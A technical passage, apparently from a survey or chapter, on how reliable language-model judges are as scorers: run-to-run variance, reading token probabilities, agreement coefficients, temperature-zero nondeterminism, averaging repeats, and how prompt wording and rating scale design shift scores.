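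The uncertainty hasn't necessarily gone away, because another run might produce different reasoning and a different number. If $X$ is the rating and $r$ the reasoning before it, the total variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid r)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid r]\big).$$

The spread in a score has two parts. The first is the average spread that remains after the reasoning is complete, and the second is the variation in the score from one piece of reasoning to another. The probabilities at the end of a single run give information only about the first part, so measuring the second requires running the scorer several times.

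Leaving out the explanation raised the mean's accuracy by 6.5 points and the mode's by 1.4 on RewardBench, averaged over the four pointwise scorers. Nearly all of this gain came from the small models. GPT-4o gained 0.6 points with the mean on RewardBench and lost 0.4 on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt per setting, with greedy decoding. Averaging over several pieces of reasoning might have restored the lost spread, but they did not test this.

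It may not be possible to leave out the reasoning for models trained to reason at length before every answer. The mean is then less informative, and repeated runs become the main evidence of uncertainty.

### Getting at the probabilities

A developer who runs an open model can read the probability of every token. Companies that host models decide what to reveal, and some interfaces return no probabilities. Sampling is then the only way to estimate the mean score.

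Other interfaces return only the most probable tokens, typically 20. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested whether this cap matters when a model answers YES or NO when asked if a solution to a math problem is correct. They ranked solutions by the probability of YES and measured how often a correct solution ranked above a wrong one. The cap changed this figure by less than 0.0001.

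A cap of 20 tokens should also cause little error on a ten-point scale. If the missing tokens have a total probability of $\varepsilon$, the mean of the visible numbers can be off by at most $9\varepsilon$, or 0.18 points when 2% is missing. A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 possible answers, so the cap could hide many of them.

Their results also show how much information a plain YES or NO leaves out. For Qwen2.5 on grade-school math problems, the probability ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 87% of the time, compared with 58% for the YES or NO, counting ties as half. Between 68% and 96% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, so even small differences, such as between 0.98 and 0.999, evidently carried information. These were verdicts on mathematics, and ratings of style or helpfulness may behave differently.

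Software also has to find the right tokens. Gulati and Wunder matched every token that began like "NO", which in one model's vocabulary meant 765 tokens, including "not" and "November". The mistake hardly affected the ranking in their case.

A similar mistake with numbers can be serious. Some models split 85 into the tokens 8 and 5, and software that reads only the first token would record 8. On a ten-point scale, such software can misread 10 as 1. Suppose a scorer gives 10 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4. The correct mean is 9.6, but the misreading lowers it to 4.2, which makes an excellent reply look mediocre. To correct this, the software can calculate the probability of 10 by multiplying the probability that the first token is 1 by the probability that 0 comes next. It should count a rating of 1 only when the number ends after the 1. Ending the scale at 9, as Licht and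 colleagues did, avoids the problem.

When the scorer writes more than a number, the software also needs a rule for finding the rating. When their prompt did not fix the format of the answer, Wang and colleagues read the rating at the last position where rating tokens had a total probability above 0.5. If no position qualified, they recorded the minimum score of 1. This default makes a formatting failure look like a very low rating, so anyone who adopts it should count how often it applies.

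A finer scale doesn't guarantee finer readings. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had a model rate answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about ten values. The share of answers rated below a cutoff of 30 therefore mostly reflected how often the model gave one particular number.

### Coefficients of agreement

The simplest measure of repeatability is the percentage of texts that get the same score twice. It is hard to interpret, because some agreement happens by chance and because a difference of one point counts as much as a difference of eight. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for both:

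$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two scores of the same text. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two scores picked at random from the whole collection. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. The user chooses how to measure disagreement. For labels without an order, any mismatch counts as 1. For ratings, larger differences can count more, for instance by squaring the difference.

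Alpha can be low even when scores almost always agree. Suppose a scorer labels summaries as accurate or inaccurate, and two runs agree on 90% of them. If each label makes up half the total, two labels drawn at random differ half the time, and alpha is $1 - 0.10/0.50 = 0.8$. If 95% of the labels are "accurate", two labels drawn at random differ only 9.5% of the time, and alpha is $1 - 0.10/0.095 = -0.05$. Alpha is low in the second case because two runs that ignored the texts and assigned "accurate" at random 95% of the time would agree about as often.

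The *intraclass correlation* starts from variances instead. In its simplest form, with $\sigma^2_T$ for the variance between the texts' true scores and $\sigma^2_e$ for the variance between repeats, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_e}.$$

This is the classical reliability formula, with each run treated as a repeated measurement. Other versions differ in whether they count a constant shift between runs as error.

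For numerical scores, alpha and the intraclass correlation are nearly equal. The squared difference between two scores of the same text averages $2\sigma^2_e$, and between two scores drawn at random it averages $2(\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_e)$. Substituting these averages into the formula for alpha gives the intraclass correlation. Both coefficients therefore depend on how much the texts differ, as reliability does.

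### Three identical runs

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings, at a temperature of 0.6. Llama-3.1-70B is an ordinary instruction-following model, while Qwen3-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models.

The experiments used three tasks. In SummaC, the scorer reads an article and a summary and decides whether the summary is factually consistent with the article. In SummEval, it rates summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate call for each criterion. Both tasks are pointwise. MT-Bench is pairwise, so the scorer sees two conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie.

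The accuracy columns below show results on SummaC. Each figure is the average of two accuracies, one on consistent summaries and one on inconsistent summaries, so guessing would score 50%. The standard deviation between runs is in brackets.

| Scorer | Alpha, SummaC (pointwise) | Alpha, MT-Bench (pairwise) | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
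| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% (2.06) | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% (0.50) | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% (0.32) | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the scorers reaches an alpha of 0.8, which Haldar and Hockenmaier take as the usual threshold for good agreement, though Qwen comes close on SummaC. On MT-Bench, even Qwen gave the same answer in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. The reasoning models were more consistent across runs than Llama, but the models also differ in size and age, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Adding worked examples or an instruction to think step by step barely changed alpha for all three models.

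On SummEval, agreement depended heavily on the feature. The two reasoning models were highly consistent on coherence and factual consistency but had very low alphas on fluency, the only feature on which Llama did best. If nearly all the summaries were about equally fluent, alpha would be low for the reason given above, even if the scorers weren't especially erratic. Alpha alone can't show whether this happened, so it would help to also report how often the scores matched exactly and how the ratings were distributed.

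Haldar and Hockenmaier observe that on SummEval the models agreed with themselves more than people agreed with one another. This is an easy test to pass, because people with different standards would disagree even if each were perfectly consistent. A harder test would compare the models with one person who rates the same summaries twice, but Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks contain no such data.

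A majority vote over the three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a typical single run, and for the two reasoning models it was more accurate than the best of the three. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but their evidence is weak because the drops of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points are no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Scoring without sampling looks about as accurate as a single sampled run, and the vote looks more accurate than either.

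### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Setting the temperature to zero amounts to greedy decoding, so in principle the score repeats exactly. The scorer's uncertainty remains, but the recorded scores no longer show it. Reply A from the start of this section would get 7 on every run, just like a reply for which 7 had a probability of 0.99.

A small change to the prompt can also flip the choice between two scores with nearly equal probabilities. Suppose an extra line break changes the probabilities of 7 and 8 from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. The mean rises by only 0.02, but the mode rises by a full point. Rerunning only the original prompt will not reveal this error, and averaging those runs cannot reduce it because it is the same in every run.

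Hosted models may not give the same score each time, even at temperature zero. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o Mini as a scorer. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, but the scores still varied. They note that OpenAI's interface does not guarantee identical outputs under these settings, and they don't identify the cause.

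Rounding is a likely reason that the same prompt can produce different scores. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition. A provider processes many users' requests together, and the order can change with the number of requests. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. If the scorer writes reasoning first, one changed word early in the reasoning can alter everything after it. A provider may also change its hardware or software without telling users.

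### Averaging repeated scores

If errors are independent from run to run, averaging $k$ scores divides the error variance by $k$. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability $\rho_k$ of the average when a single score has reliability $\rho$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With a reliability of 0.6, three repeats give $1.8/2.2 = 0.82$. The gains shrink as repeats accumulate: six give 0.90 and twelve give 0.95.

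If the SummaC labels are coded as 0 and 1 and alpha is used to estimate reliability, the formula implies that Qwen would need two runs to pass a reliability of 0.8, the distilled DeepSeek model three and Llama nine. Llama is right about 59% of the time, and averaging nine runs would make its label repeatable without making it a good scorer.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent and equally large. At temperature zero the errors are nearly identical, and repeating the call achieves next to nothing. Repeats also remove only the kind of error that varies between them. Suppose a reliability of 0.6 comes from a test that used a new wording of the prompt each time, and half of the error variance is due to the wording and half to random token choice. With a total variance of 1, each source contributes 0.2. Three runs of a single wording reduce only the second source, so the reliability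 is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2/3} = 0.69.$$

No number of reruns could raise it above 0.75. Using three different wordings would give the full 0.82.

Scoring each feature more than once is expensive when a model uses many features. Go and colleagues needed 520,000 calls for one collection, and scoring every feature three times would have raised that to 1.56 million. If the token probabilities are available and the scorer writes no reasoning, the weighted mean removes the randomness of token choice without extra calls. Any money for extra calls would then be better spent on varying the wording of the prompt.

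### One text or the average of many

Scores that are unreliable for single texts can still give a precise average. Dalerci and colleagues took 200 texts per task and had GPT-4o Mini score each one ten times on measures that range from 0 to 1. For faithfulness (whether an answer sticks to its source), a single text's score had a standard deviation of 0.043 between runs. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of repeated scores would fall within a range 0.17 wide. The 95% interval for the average over all the texts was 0.014 wide.

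Averaging explains most of this difference. If the errors for different texts are independent, the standard deviation of an average over 200 texts is $0.043/\sqrt{200} = 0.003$, which gives an interval about 0.012 wide. The reported width is slightly larger, as expected when some texts are less stable than others.

How reliable a score must be therefore depends on its use. A researcher comparing the average faithfulness of two chatbots over hundreds of answers can tolerate a lot of random error in each score, because averaging reduces it. A preference model that picks the best of 16 replies to one question cannot rely on averaging across answers, because its choice depends on each reply's own scores.

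A narrow interval also does not measure errors that all the scores share. On the same texts, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average faithfulness score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823. This gap is more than five times the width of GPT-4o Mini's interval, so rerunning either scorer would not remove it.

### Repeating a score years later

All of these tests require the model to still be available. Go and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Other people can reanalyse the published scores, but nobody can use the model to score new replies or rescore old ones to check whether the numbers repeat.

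Saved scores remain useful in such cases. To compare open models with the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Zawistowski recalculated the GPT models' correlations with human ratings from scores that other researchers had released, instead of rerunning the models. For relevance, the correlation was 0.395 for scores from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 0.459 for a set labelled only "ChatGPT". The two sets differ in size and come from different studies, so the gap may be unrelated to the model version. This can't be checked, because the label "ChatGPT" doesn't identify the version.

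A usable record of a score includes the exact model version, the full prompt, the decoding settings, the raw output and, if the interface returns them, the probabilities. Scores from open models are easier to repeat because anyone can keep a copy of the model files and run them later, although different hardware may still cause small changes.

A successor that replaces a withdrawn scorer is a new measuring instrument. In a compositional preference model, the means, standard deviations and weights all come from the old scorer's ratings. If the new scorer is more lenient by the same amount on every response, the difference cancels when two responses are compared. But if it spreads its factuality ratings more widely, the old weight gives factuality too much influence, and the developer has to score the training pairs again and refit the model.

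## How wording and rating scale change the score

Rerunning a prompt shows how much a score varies when the prompt stays the same. But someone who wants readability scores could also phrase the question differently, list the score levels from 5 down to 1, name them A to E, or ask for a number from 0 to 20 instead of 1 to 10. In practice all of these choices change the result, though ideally none would, because the text and the property being scored stay the same.

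### Shifted scores and reordered texts

Suppose a scorer rates five replies with one prompt and then with two other versions of it.

| Prompt | Scores of the five replies | Scores that changed | Average change | Rank correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | | | |
| Version A | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Version B | 5, 4, 6, 8, 7 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

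Version A changes every score but keeps the ranking the same, while version B changes fewer scores but swaps two pairs of replies in the ranking. In a compositional preference model, the shift in version A cancels out, and refitting the weights can compensate for a stretched scale. Neither cancellation nor refitting undoes the swaps in version B.

Shifts in scores still matter to anyone who uses a cutoff, such as discarding every reply below 5. A prompt can also preserve the ranking while moving the good replies' scores closer together and the poor replies' scores further apart, which a single weight per feature can't correct.

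Many studies report only how many scores changed or by how much. Version A looks worse than version B by those measures, although A is harmless for most purposes.

### The same question in other words

*JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark of 880 items from four evaluation tasks, each with two instructions that ask for the same decision in different words. The benchmark measures stability separately from correctness, so a scorer that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings gets full marks.

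According to the benchmark's documentation, a scorer may also give the same text different scores when an identical prompt is run twice. If two wordings give different scores for 12% of texts, and two runs of one wording give different scores for 8%, only about a third of the changes between wordings come from the wording itself. Averaging many runs before comparing prompts removes most of this noise. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which tests scorers on solutions to research-level mathematics problems, averages 64 scores per solution for this purpose.

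It is less clear how much a prompt can change before it becomes a different question. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses 15 groups of five prompts. The prompts in a group share a task but differ in the scorer's role ("expert evaluator" or "judge"), the verb ("assess", "evaluate" or "rate"), the sentence structure and the strictness of the output format. Choi and colleagues are much stricter. They made only small edits to their prompts, and they regard a full rewording as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

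That makes sense for a developer who has settled on one prompt, but it is less helpful to someone who knows only that a column of numbers measures "readability". Dozens of prompts could ask for readability, and the name doesn't show which one produced the scores.

### Questions that run against their scale

Wording can also cause problems when two parts of a prompt conflict. Five of Go and colleagues' prompts describe a flaw but give high scores to its absence. For the feature "biased", the scorer must judge whether a reply "is biased or one-sided" and "score that" from 1 to 10, where 10 means not biased at all.

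Even occasional reversals can greatly weaken the correlation between intended and recorded ratings. Suppose the scorer follows the endpoints for most replies but follows the question for a random share $q$ of them, recording $11 - s$ instead of $s$. If the intended ratings centre on 5.5, the correlation is $1 - 2q$, or 0.8 with one reversal in ten. It falls further when most replies deserve a high rating. If the intended ratings average 9 with a standard deviation of 1, one reversal in ten lowers the correlation to 0.34, because a reversed 9 becomes a 2.

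The fitted weights suggest that the scorers followed the endpoints most of the time. If they had reversed nearly every rating, and people dislike these flaws, the weights would be negative. Four of the five are positive with both GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL. The exception is "fail-to-consider-individual-preferences", at −0.056 with GPT-3.5 and −0.042 with Flan-T5-XL, but its overlap with other features could also explain the negative weights.

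Scores may still occasionally be reversed. In one printed example, a user asks whether climate change is raising temperatures above normal. GPT-3.5 gave the reply "Climate change increases global temperature" full marks for factuality, but for considering the user's context it scored the reply as low as the one-word reply "Robots" in the Java example. The low context score is consistent with a reversal, but the five-word reply may simply ignore the context.

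### What the paraphrase test could detect

Go and colleagues tested their prompts by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the description and endpoints of every feature. They then used Flan-T5-XL as the scorer and picked the best of 16 replies, as before. Over five runs, the rewritten prompts had a win rate of 0.717 (standard error 0.023), compared with 0.742 (standard error 0.034) for the originals. They conclude that the difference is not statistically significant and that the model is somewhat robust to the wording.

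The test is too imprecise to show much robustness. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.023^2 + 0.034^2} = 0.041.$$

The observed drop is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 5.5-point gain to a 10.5-point drop. The true drop would have to be about 11.5 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. By comparison, using all fourteen features instead of helpfulness alone raised the win rate by only 3.5 points.

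The win rate also doesn't show whether individual scores changed. It records how often Claude 2 preferred the chosen reply to a random one. Rewording could change every feature score and every choice, and the win rate would stay the same if Claude 2 preferred the new choices just as often. If Go and colleagues refitted the weights for the new prompts, that would have hidden any consistent shift or reversal in the scores. A direct test would score the same replies with both prompts and report the correlation for each feature.

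Some of the rewrites also change the prompt's meaning. "Is biased or one-sided" became "presents an objective and impartial perspective", which removes the conflict with the scale. The new prompts for "repetitive" and "too-long" also remove it, but the two "fail-to-consider" prompts keep it. "Is specific enough" became "is detailed and precise", which brings specificity closer to the separate feature for detail. Fixing three prompts may have raised the win rate while other changes lowered it, and these effects can't be separated using the overall win rate alone.

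The test used only Flan-T5-XL, so it provides no evidence about GPT-3.5, the scorer behind the highest win rates and the published examples.

### The order and names of the score levels

Many scoring prompts include a rubric that describes each score level. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the descriptions of five levels and changed only their presentation. They listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and replaced the numbers with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. The scorer ran at temperature zero and wrote feedback before each score.

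The table shows results for 2,780 human-rated replies from BiGGen Bench. The correlations measure how closely the scorer's ranking matches the human ranking.

| Scorer | Scores changed, reversed order | Scores changed, letters | Correlation, original prompt | Correlation, reversed order | Correlation, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 18.2% | 0.567 | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 19.9% | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.541 |
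| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 25.1% | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 30.5% | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.484 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.510 |

Reversing the order changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, but its agreement with people rose slightly. Most of the changes were small, and the scores that changed moved by 1.1 to 1.2 points on average.

A correlation of about 0.5 with the human ratings is too weak to show that the rankings stayed intact. If two sets of scores each have a correlation of $r$ with the human ratings, their correlation with each other can be as low as $2r^2 - 1$, which is −0.5 when $r$ is 0.5. The two prompts were about equally accurate on average, but they may have produced different errors. The correlation between the two sets of scores would show how similar the rankings were, but Li and colleagues report only the share of scores that changed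 and the average change. They also don't subtract the changes that rerunning the original prompt would cause, which may not be negligible when a scorer writes feedback first.

Li and colleagues advise departing from convention in a structured way, for example with a descending rubric or letter grades. The evidence for this is thin. Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's correlation on BiGGen Bench from 0.567 to 0.575 but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 0.542 to 0.514. They warn against random rubric order, but it gave GPT-4o its best result on this dataset, 0.595. The differences are small, and a developer who wants to use an unconventional format should check it on their own scorer and data.

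Adding a reference answer had a larger effect. One labelled with the top score of 5 changed between 35% and 49% of the scores on the two datasets with human ratings. This may be an improvement, because a good answer gives the scorer new information, and agreement with human ratings was among the best in the study. But the label itself can cause problems. When the reference answer was labelled with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give other replies scores close to that label.

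### Four sets of numbers for one scale

Scales from 1 to 5 and from 3 to 7 both have five levels. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked small open models to rate the coherence of news summaries on four five-level scales. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings.

| Scorer | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
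| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

If a scorer added 2 to every score when the scale moved from 1–5 to 3–7, the correlation would stay the same. The differences in correlation between scales therefore come from changes in the ranking or from ties. For Llama, the gap between the worst and best scales is 0.169, well beyond the reported uncertainty.

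This is probably because the models overused certain numbers regardless of what they meant. On the 2–6 scale, Llama most often gave a 4, while the smaller Qwen models most often gave a 2, the lowest score. On the 0–4 scale, where 2 is the middle score, it was again the smaller Qwen models' most probable first token, although people most often gave a 3. Some of the 2s on the 2–6 scale may instead be unreadable answers, which Fujinuma recorded as the lowest score.

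Fujinuma reduced the problem with contrastive decoding, which subtracts a multiple of a smaller model's log-probabilities from those of the main model:

$$\log p_{\text{main}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}.$$

Models from the same family tend to overuse the same numbers, so the subtraction partly cancels this bias. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average correlation over the four scales rose from 0.392 to 0.438. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for stronger scorers.

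### Sixteen scales for the same texts

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reports the broadest test with recent models. It compares 16 scales, covering every combination of whether the scale allows decimals, whether it has negative numbers, and whether its range covers 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. For example, one scale uses whole numbers from 1 to 5, and another allows any number between −10 and 10.

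Five models rated the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash, all at low reasoning settings. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

To compare scales, Jo and colleagues convert each score to a number between 0 and 1. If text $i$ gets score $r_{i,s}$ on a scale $s$ that runs from $a_s$ to $b_s$, the normalised score is

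$$z_{i,s} = \frac{r_{i,s} - a_s}{b_s - a_s}.$$

A 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a +2 on a scale from −5 to +5 both become 0.7. They then compare pairs of scales, $s$ and $t$, that differ in only one of the three respects. *Numerical sensitivity* is the average distance that a score moves, taken over all $N$ texts:

$$\text{numerical sensitivity} = \frac{|z_{1,s} - z_{1,t}| + \dots + |z_{N,s} - z_{N,t}|}{N}.$$

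*Semantic sensitivity* is the share of texts that change category. The function $g$ assigns each normalised score to the low, middle or high third of the scale:

$$\text{semantic sensitivity} = \frac{\text{number of texts with } g(z_{i,s}) \neq g(z_{i,t})}{N}.$$

The two measures can diverge. A move from 0.30 to 0.36 is small but crosses from the bottom third to the middle third, while a move from 0.70 to 0.95 is large but stays in the top third. The table averages over all tasks, models and prompts.

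| What changed | Average movement | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| With or without negative numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Changing one part of the rating scale moves scores by about a tenth of the scale's length and puts about one text in five in a different category.

Rounding explains some of this on short scales but very little on long ones. If scores on a continuous scale were spread evenly, rounding them to three levels would move them by 0.125 on average and change the category of about 17% of texts. Jo and colleagues found a movement of 0.146 between the two formats on 3-point scales, not much more than that. With 21 levels, rounding should move scores by about 0.013 and change the category of fewer than 2% of texts, but they observed a movement of 0.078, and at least 18% of texts changed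 category at every scale length.

Some of the remaining change in scores is variation between runs. The open models ran at a temperature of 1, and the two formulas don't subtract the change that a second run on the same scale would produce. The whole-number prompts also included verbal labels for intermediate levels, such as "slightly" or "strongly", so the formats differ in more than the use of decimals.

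The effect of changing the scale depended much more on the property being scored than on the model. Depending on which part of the scale changed, 8% to 10% of texts changed category for sentiment, 13% to 15% for political leaning and 29% to 40% for toxicity. The property explained 58.9% of the variation in semantic sensitivity, and the choice of model only 1.3%. Scale design mattered more for numerical sensitivity, explaining 40.3% of the variation.

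Neither formula separates a shift from a reordering, but agreement with human labels can limit how much reordering is possible. For sentiment, the rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.95 on every scale. The rankings on any two scales must therefore have a correlation of at least $2(0.87)^2 - 1 \approx 0.51$ with each other, which limits how much their order can differ. For toxicity, the correlations were only 0.24 to 0.38, which allows almost any amount of reordering. These low correlations don't necessarily mean poor scoring, because the toxicity labels give the share of people who called a comment toxic, not how toxic it was.

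Jo and colleagues also tried a rubric that splits each property into several dimensions, such as insults, threats and profanity for toxicity. They reasoned that a rubric should help if the problem was identifying what to look for, but not if it was turning a judgement into a number. The rubric hardly changed sensitivity, and it lowered agreement with the political labels, though those labels describe the news outlet rather than the sentence.

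This suggests that the conversion into numbers is the main source of the problem. The rubric described evidence only for the low, middle and high parts of the scale, so a rubric that defines each level might still help. More reasoning helped the three open models only slightly. For Qwen3.8, it raised the share of texts that changed category between scale lengths from 19.1% to 22.0%.

### Negative numbers and properties that start at zero

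On continuous toxicity scales without negative numbers, 12% to 22% of comments scored in the top third, compared with 47% to 52% on those centred on 0. This appears to be because toxicity, unlike sentiment, doesn't have two opposite poles with neutral in the middle. A comment can't be less toxic than not toxic at all.

Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic", although the prompt assigned the lowest number to comments without any toxicity. Suppose a comment is 40% of the way from harmless to extremely toxic. On a scale from 0 to 10 it gets a 4, which normalises to 0.4 and falls in the middle third. On a scale from −5 to +5, a scorer that starts at 0 gives it +2, which normalises to 0.7 and falls in the top third. A harmless comment gets 0 and lands in the middle. If $z$ is the normalised score on the first scale, the score on the second is

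$$z' = 0.5 + \frac{z}{2}.$$

If every comment followed this formula, the ranking would stay the same and refitted weights would compensate for the change. If the scorer instead gave −5 to some harmless comments and 0 to others, equally harmless comments would differ by half the scale. The shares in each category aren't enough to determine which happened.

People make a similar adjustment. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, even though the verbal endpoints were the same. Respondents took negative numbers to mean that an opposite quality was present, not just that the rated quality was absent. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend scales without negative numbers for properties that run from absent to strong. Toxicity was the only such property they tested, so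 something else about it may have contributed to the effect.

### Overused and underused numbers

A 100-point scale adds little detail if the model uses only a few of its values. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate news summaries from 1 to 100, and collected 64,000 ratings. Most fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers. Ratings of 90 and 95 were common, 92 was rare, and almost none were below 60. Stureborg and colleagues note that school grades often leave the same range unused.

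Models released after GPT-4 also favor certain numbers. Jo and colleagues found that scores clustered at the midpoint and at whole numbers. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, 89% to 97% of the percentages that the GPT-5.4 models recommended without web search were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread over whole numbers. Recommending a portfolio isn't the same as scoring a text, though, and rounding may be sensible there.

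*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures a model's preference for certain numbers without giving it a text to score. It asks the model for a random number within the scale's range, using up to 100 differently worded prompts, and averages the probability of each possible answer across the prompts. A second version puts the scoring instructions before the request, because the preferences may depend on the task. The method assumes that a model overuses the same numbers when it scores a text as when it picks a number at random.

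Models differ in which part of a rating scale they overuse. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, used much of a scale from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 models scored most solutions near 10, which leaves little room to separate the best solutions from good ones. *GUIDE* (2025) compared human and model ratings of research papers. The human ratings averaged 5.13, with a variance of 1.46, while the models' ratings had higher averages and variances between 0.10 and 0.26. Low variance can make scores less useful, since a scorer with no variance, such as one that gives every paper a 6.5, provides no information about which papers are better, but *GUIDE* interprets it as a sign of consistency.

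Clustered ratings can mean that a scorer avoids the ends of the scale or that the texts really are similar. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) ruled out similarity with a balanced sample of 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, with about 100 at each level from 0 to 5 according to human scores. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed *central tendency*, giving too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s.

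GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, so the problem would not have been visible in a summary figure. Thirty example drawings, five for each level, didn't remove the effect, and neither did a prompt without medical terms. The best models that Zhang and colleagues trained on scored drawings matched the true distribution much more closely. The scorers rated images rather than texts, but they received the same kind of instructions, with a description of every level.

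Standardising the scores doesn't restore the detail lost when most replies get the same score. If a scorer gives nearly every reply an 8, the feature's standard deviation might be only 0.4. A 7 then counts as 2.5 standard deviations below an 8, even if an 8 was almost as probable. When the probabilities of each score are available, using the probability-weighted mean can recover some of that detail.

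### How many points to offer

A short scale produces many ties, and a long one contains numbers the scorer rarely uses. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score summaries on several scales for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They measured its agreement with expert ratings using Kendall's tau, averaged over the four features. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs of summaries that GPT-4 and the experts rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

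| Scale | One score | Average of ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5, in steps of a third | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

Scores on the 1–10 scale agreed best with the experts, although the 1–100 scale was slightly better for coherence (0.463 against 0.450). Averaging ten scores helped on the 1–5 scale, where it breaks many ties, but lowered agreement on the 1–10 scale for all four features.

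Stureborg and colleagues took single scores at a temperature of 0 and the ten scores at a temperature of 1, so the comparison changes both the temperature and the number of scores and doesn't show that averaging itself does harm. An average of ten random scores still contains some noise.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, over six benchmarks and several scorers, a scale from 0 to 5 came closest to the human scores and a scale from 0 to 10 was consistently the weakest. This appears to be the opposite of what Stureborg and colleagues found, but they measured agreement in ranking, while the 2026 paper measured absolute agreement, meaning how close the numbers were after adjusting for the length of the scale. A scorer can rank texts better on a longer scale and still be further from the human numbers because it is too lenient. For a preference model that subtracts scores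 and learns its own weights, the ranking result is more relevant, but it comes from one 2023 model and one set of summaries.

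## How the surrounding context changes the score

A change in context can change a score even when the question and the scale stay the same. The *context* of a score is everything in the prompt besides the question and the text to score, together with the text's subject, language and audience. It includes reference answers, other texts in the same prompt and other scores in the same answer. Li and colleagues found that adding a reference answer can change many scores.

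### Several scores in one answer

The most efficient way to score four features is to ask for all four numbers at once. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so an earlier number can influence a later one, an effect called *anchoring*.

Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one answer, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores. GPT-4's coherence score therefore explains about 96% of the variance in its consistency score, so the second score adds very little information.

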